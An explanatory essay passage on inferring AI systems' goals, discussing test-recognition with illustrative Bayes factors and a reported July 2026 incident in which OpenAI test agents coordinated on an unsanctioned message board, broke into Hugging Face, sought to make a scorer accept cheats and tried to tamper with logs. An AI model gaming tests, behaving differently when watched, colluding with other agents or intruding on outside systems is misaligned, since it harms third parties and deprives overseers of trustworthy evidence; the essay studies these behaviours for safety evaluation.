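Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. Running a network on a few examples from each task would presumably show which one it had learned, so the information was in the parameters and the probes failed to extract it. The parameters are hard to read partly because a network's units can change places without changing what it does. Also, a network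 that sorts examples into two groups has a goal only in a very weak sense.

Their objection about other agents is stronger. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away. The second mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the first mouse has to consider what the second believes about the first, and so on. MacDermott and colleagues' measure treats everything outside the system as an environment that does not reason about the system. Some methods include other agents' reasoning, but the calculation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

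Rajcic and Søgaard suggest replacing a score with simulations. Developers would put a system in a realistic imitation of its intended setting, along with other agents, and watch how it behaves over time. They could see whether it persists when something gets in its way and whether it respects the other participants' norms, without having to decide what it wants. Pilots train in simulators for the same reason, so that they don't make dangerous mistakes in a real aircraft.

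This is sensible advice for anyone who mainly wants to know how a system will behave in familiar situations. But it gives up one of the main benefits of knowing an agent's goal, which is being able to predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has simulated. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation may not match reality and that people will keep finding new uses for AI systems. The simulation also has to be realistic enough that the system can't tell it is being simulated.

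### Passing because it is a test

An agent may behave differently because it is being tested, whereas weighing a stone doesn't change its weight. This affects how much evidence a good test result provides. Arghal and colleagues mention it as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone, since a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities, whenever that served its goals.

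The numbers in the following example are only illustrative. Suppose an aligned system, meaning one with the goals its developers intended, passes a safety test 99 percent of the time. A misaligned system passes 50 percent of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 99 percent of the time if it does. If r is the probability that it recognises the test, the Bayes factor from a pass is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99\,r + 0.5\,(1-r)}$$

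The likelihood ratio for a pass is 1.98 if a misaligned system never recognises the test, 1.33 if it does so half the time, and 1 if it always does, in which case a pass provides no evidence.

How much it helps to repeat a test depends on why a system sometimes fails to recognise it. Every misaligned system may have an even chance of recognising each new test. Or half of all misaligned systems may be good enough to recognise every test, while the other half never do. The table compares these two cases with the extremes.

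| When a misaligned system recognises the test | One pass, in favour of aligned | 20 passes in a row, in favour of aligned | One failure, in favour of misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.98 | 858,000 | 50 |
| Half the time, independently for each test | 1.33 | 295 | 25.5 |
| Always for half of misaligned systems, never for the rest | 1.33 | 2.0 | 25.5 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single pass gives the same Bayes factor in the second and third rows, but 20 passes give one almost 150 times as large in the second. In the third row, the tests quickly rule out the systems that never recognise them but not the others, so the Bayes factor cannot get above 2 however many tests the developers run. Someone who assumed the tests were independent would be far too confident.

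One failed test is much stronger evidence of misalignment than one passed test is of alignment, because aligned systems rarely fail. This holds as long as misaligned systems sometimes don't notice that they are being tested.

Measuring a parameter can also distort the result. Many people's blood pressure rises when a doctor takes it. The size of this error doesn't depend on what result anyone wants, so doctors can estimate it by comparing their readings with ones taken at home. But a misaligned system could adjust its behaviour to produce whatever result the testers hoped to see, and if it also recognised their attempts to check for this, those checks would be misleading too.

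A system may behave differently in a test without having a goal. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. The software was just following a rule written by people who wanted the cars to pass. A network could likewise learn a rule in training such as "be careful when the text looks like an exam". Recognising tests is not a sign of bad goals either, since an aligned system could recognise every test and still behave the same way everywhere.

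None of the measures above solves this problem. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score applies only to situations in which the system has been observed, and that a goal that fits there may not fit elsewhere. Rotating the grid for GPT-OSS-20B was a good check for habits, but the rotated grid was just as obviously a test. Better evidence would have to come from ordinary use, or from tests that a system cannot distinguish from it.

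### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a research nonprofit, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and had to choose between the agents' possible motives.

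The agents' goal may have been to steal the answers to the problems, or to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept cheats. The second seemed to the investigators to be the main goal.

The timing supports this. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had found a cheat for the entire test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. Once they had a cheat for every problem, they no longer needed the answers, but they did need the scorer to accept their submissions. If, again only for illustration, agents interested in the scorer would behave this way 80 percent of the time and agents interested in the answers 10 percent of the time, the Bayes factor would be 8. That is enough to prefer the first explanation but not to exclude the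 second. Some agents could also have had one motive and some the other.

Both motives may have been means to a good score. An experiment like the ones with the mouse on the ice could in principle separate them. If the agents already had a full description of the scorer, wanting to understand it would give them no reason to attack anyone, but wanting the answers still would. The result would not show whether a good score was their final goal or a means to something else.

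Some of the evidence counts against the idea that each agent wanted a good score for itself. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent whose written reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". It first tried to delay, but the other agents apparently persuaded it to try an experiment that would make it fail individually. This fits an agent that cares about the group's success, but also a system that tends to follow persuasive messages and has no settled goal. One such episode is not enough to decide between them.

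The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. If the model tends to accept the reasons agents give for their actions, its analysis will reflect those stated motives, whether or not they guided the agents. The sequence of events is firmer evidence because it depends less on taking the agents at their word.

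The incident also complicates the safety-test example, which relies on the assumption that a misaligned system behaves better when it recognises a test. These agents studied the scorer for days, so they evidently knew that something was scoring them, and that knowledge seems to have led to the bad behaviour. However, the attack doesn't show how the same agents would behave on a task with no scorer to deceive.

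METR has since called for broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. If training had repeatedly rewarded agents for getting past a scorer, a motive to do so would have had a high prior probability before anyone read the message board. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.
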